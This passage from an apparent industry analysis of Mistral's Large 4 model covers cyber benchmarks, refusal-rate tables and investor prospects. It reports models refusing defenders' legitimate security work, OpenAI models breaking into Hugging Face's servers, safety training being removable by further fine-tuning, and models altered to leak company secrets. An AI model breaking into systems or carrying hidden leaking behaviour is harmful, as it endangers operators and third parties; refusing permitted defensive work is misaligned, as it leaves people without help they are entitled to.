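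But that test partly measures whether a model will attempt the task. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score near zero because they refuse it, as Mistral acknowledged at the preview. GLM-5.3 scores 29% while its Flash version scores 74%, which also suggests that something besides skill affects the results.

Mistral argues that these refusals hurt defenders, who often have to reproduce a flaw to prove that it is real. A case from July supports this. After OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, Hugging Face's staff tried to respond with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work. The staff then switched to an open model from Z.ai, according to Nolan. The incident is a good argument for open-weight models in security work but a weaker one for Mistral, since a Chinese model did the work.

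The same skills help attackers, and Mistral claims strength in both attack and defence, according to Ortiz (2026), in *Why Mistral's 1T model is a hedge against lock-in*. Before publishing the weights, Mistral gave security companies, vetted partners and state authorities a version with weaker moderation and asked them to look for dangerous behaviour. That version is not part of the public release. Mistral also published refusal rates on harmful cyber requests from three public test sets:

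| Model | Harmful cyber requests refused |
|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 97% |
| Mistral Large 4, preview | 95% |
| Kimi K3 | 94% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87% |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 84% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51% |

The released model refuses 96.6% of harmful requests, so about one in thirty gets through. Maier reports that Mistral has already seen some misuse in live traffic and is adjusting its safeguards. It can do that on its own service, but it can't monitor copies that other people run privately. Maier's main objection is that anyone with the weights can remove the safety training by training the model further, and the refusal rates don't measure how easy that is. This applies to every model in the table because all are open-weight.

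The American consultancy Booz Allen tested Large 4 on its private benchmark for finding flaws in source code. According to a statement in Mistral's announcement, the model found as many flaws as other leading security models, at an attractive cost. This supports Mistral's claims about the model's ability, but Booz Allen is a partner, so its endorsement is weaker evidence than an independent test would be. The statement also doesn't address misuse.

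### What investors can learn from Large 4

An investor could take Large 4 as evidence that Mistral uses its money well. Stock called the 10-megawatt cluster "a fraction of what all the competitors use". That is plausible for the large American companies, but Franzen notes that competitors don't publish comparable training figures, so it is hard to judge Mistral's efficiency from the claim. A cheap training run also doesn't help customers much if the finished model costs more to use than its rivals.

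The release also shows that Mistral has to persuade customers to rule out Chinese models, because a customer who accepts them can download a better or cheaper one. Stock told Nolan that future export controls might cover Chinese models and that a developer could alter a model to leak a company's secrets. The risk from export controls is small, since Stock himself argued that nobody can cut off access to published weights. The risk of leaks is more serious, because a buyer can't easily inspect a trillion parameters for hidden behaviour. But a model can only leak secrets through an outside connection, which a careful customer can block.

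The €3 billion could pay for larger training runs. Mistral aims to have 200 megawatts of computing capacity by the end of 2027, twenty times the size of the cluster that trained Large 4, although Microsoft and other customers will use part of it. Mistral reports "no signs of saturation" in its reinforcement learning, and Lample told Franzen that larger models would follow. Mistral first has to order, install and test the chips for them, so the September money is unlikely to contribute much to a model before 2027.
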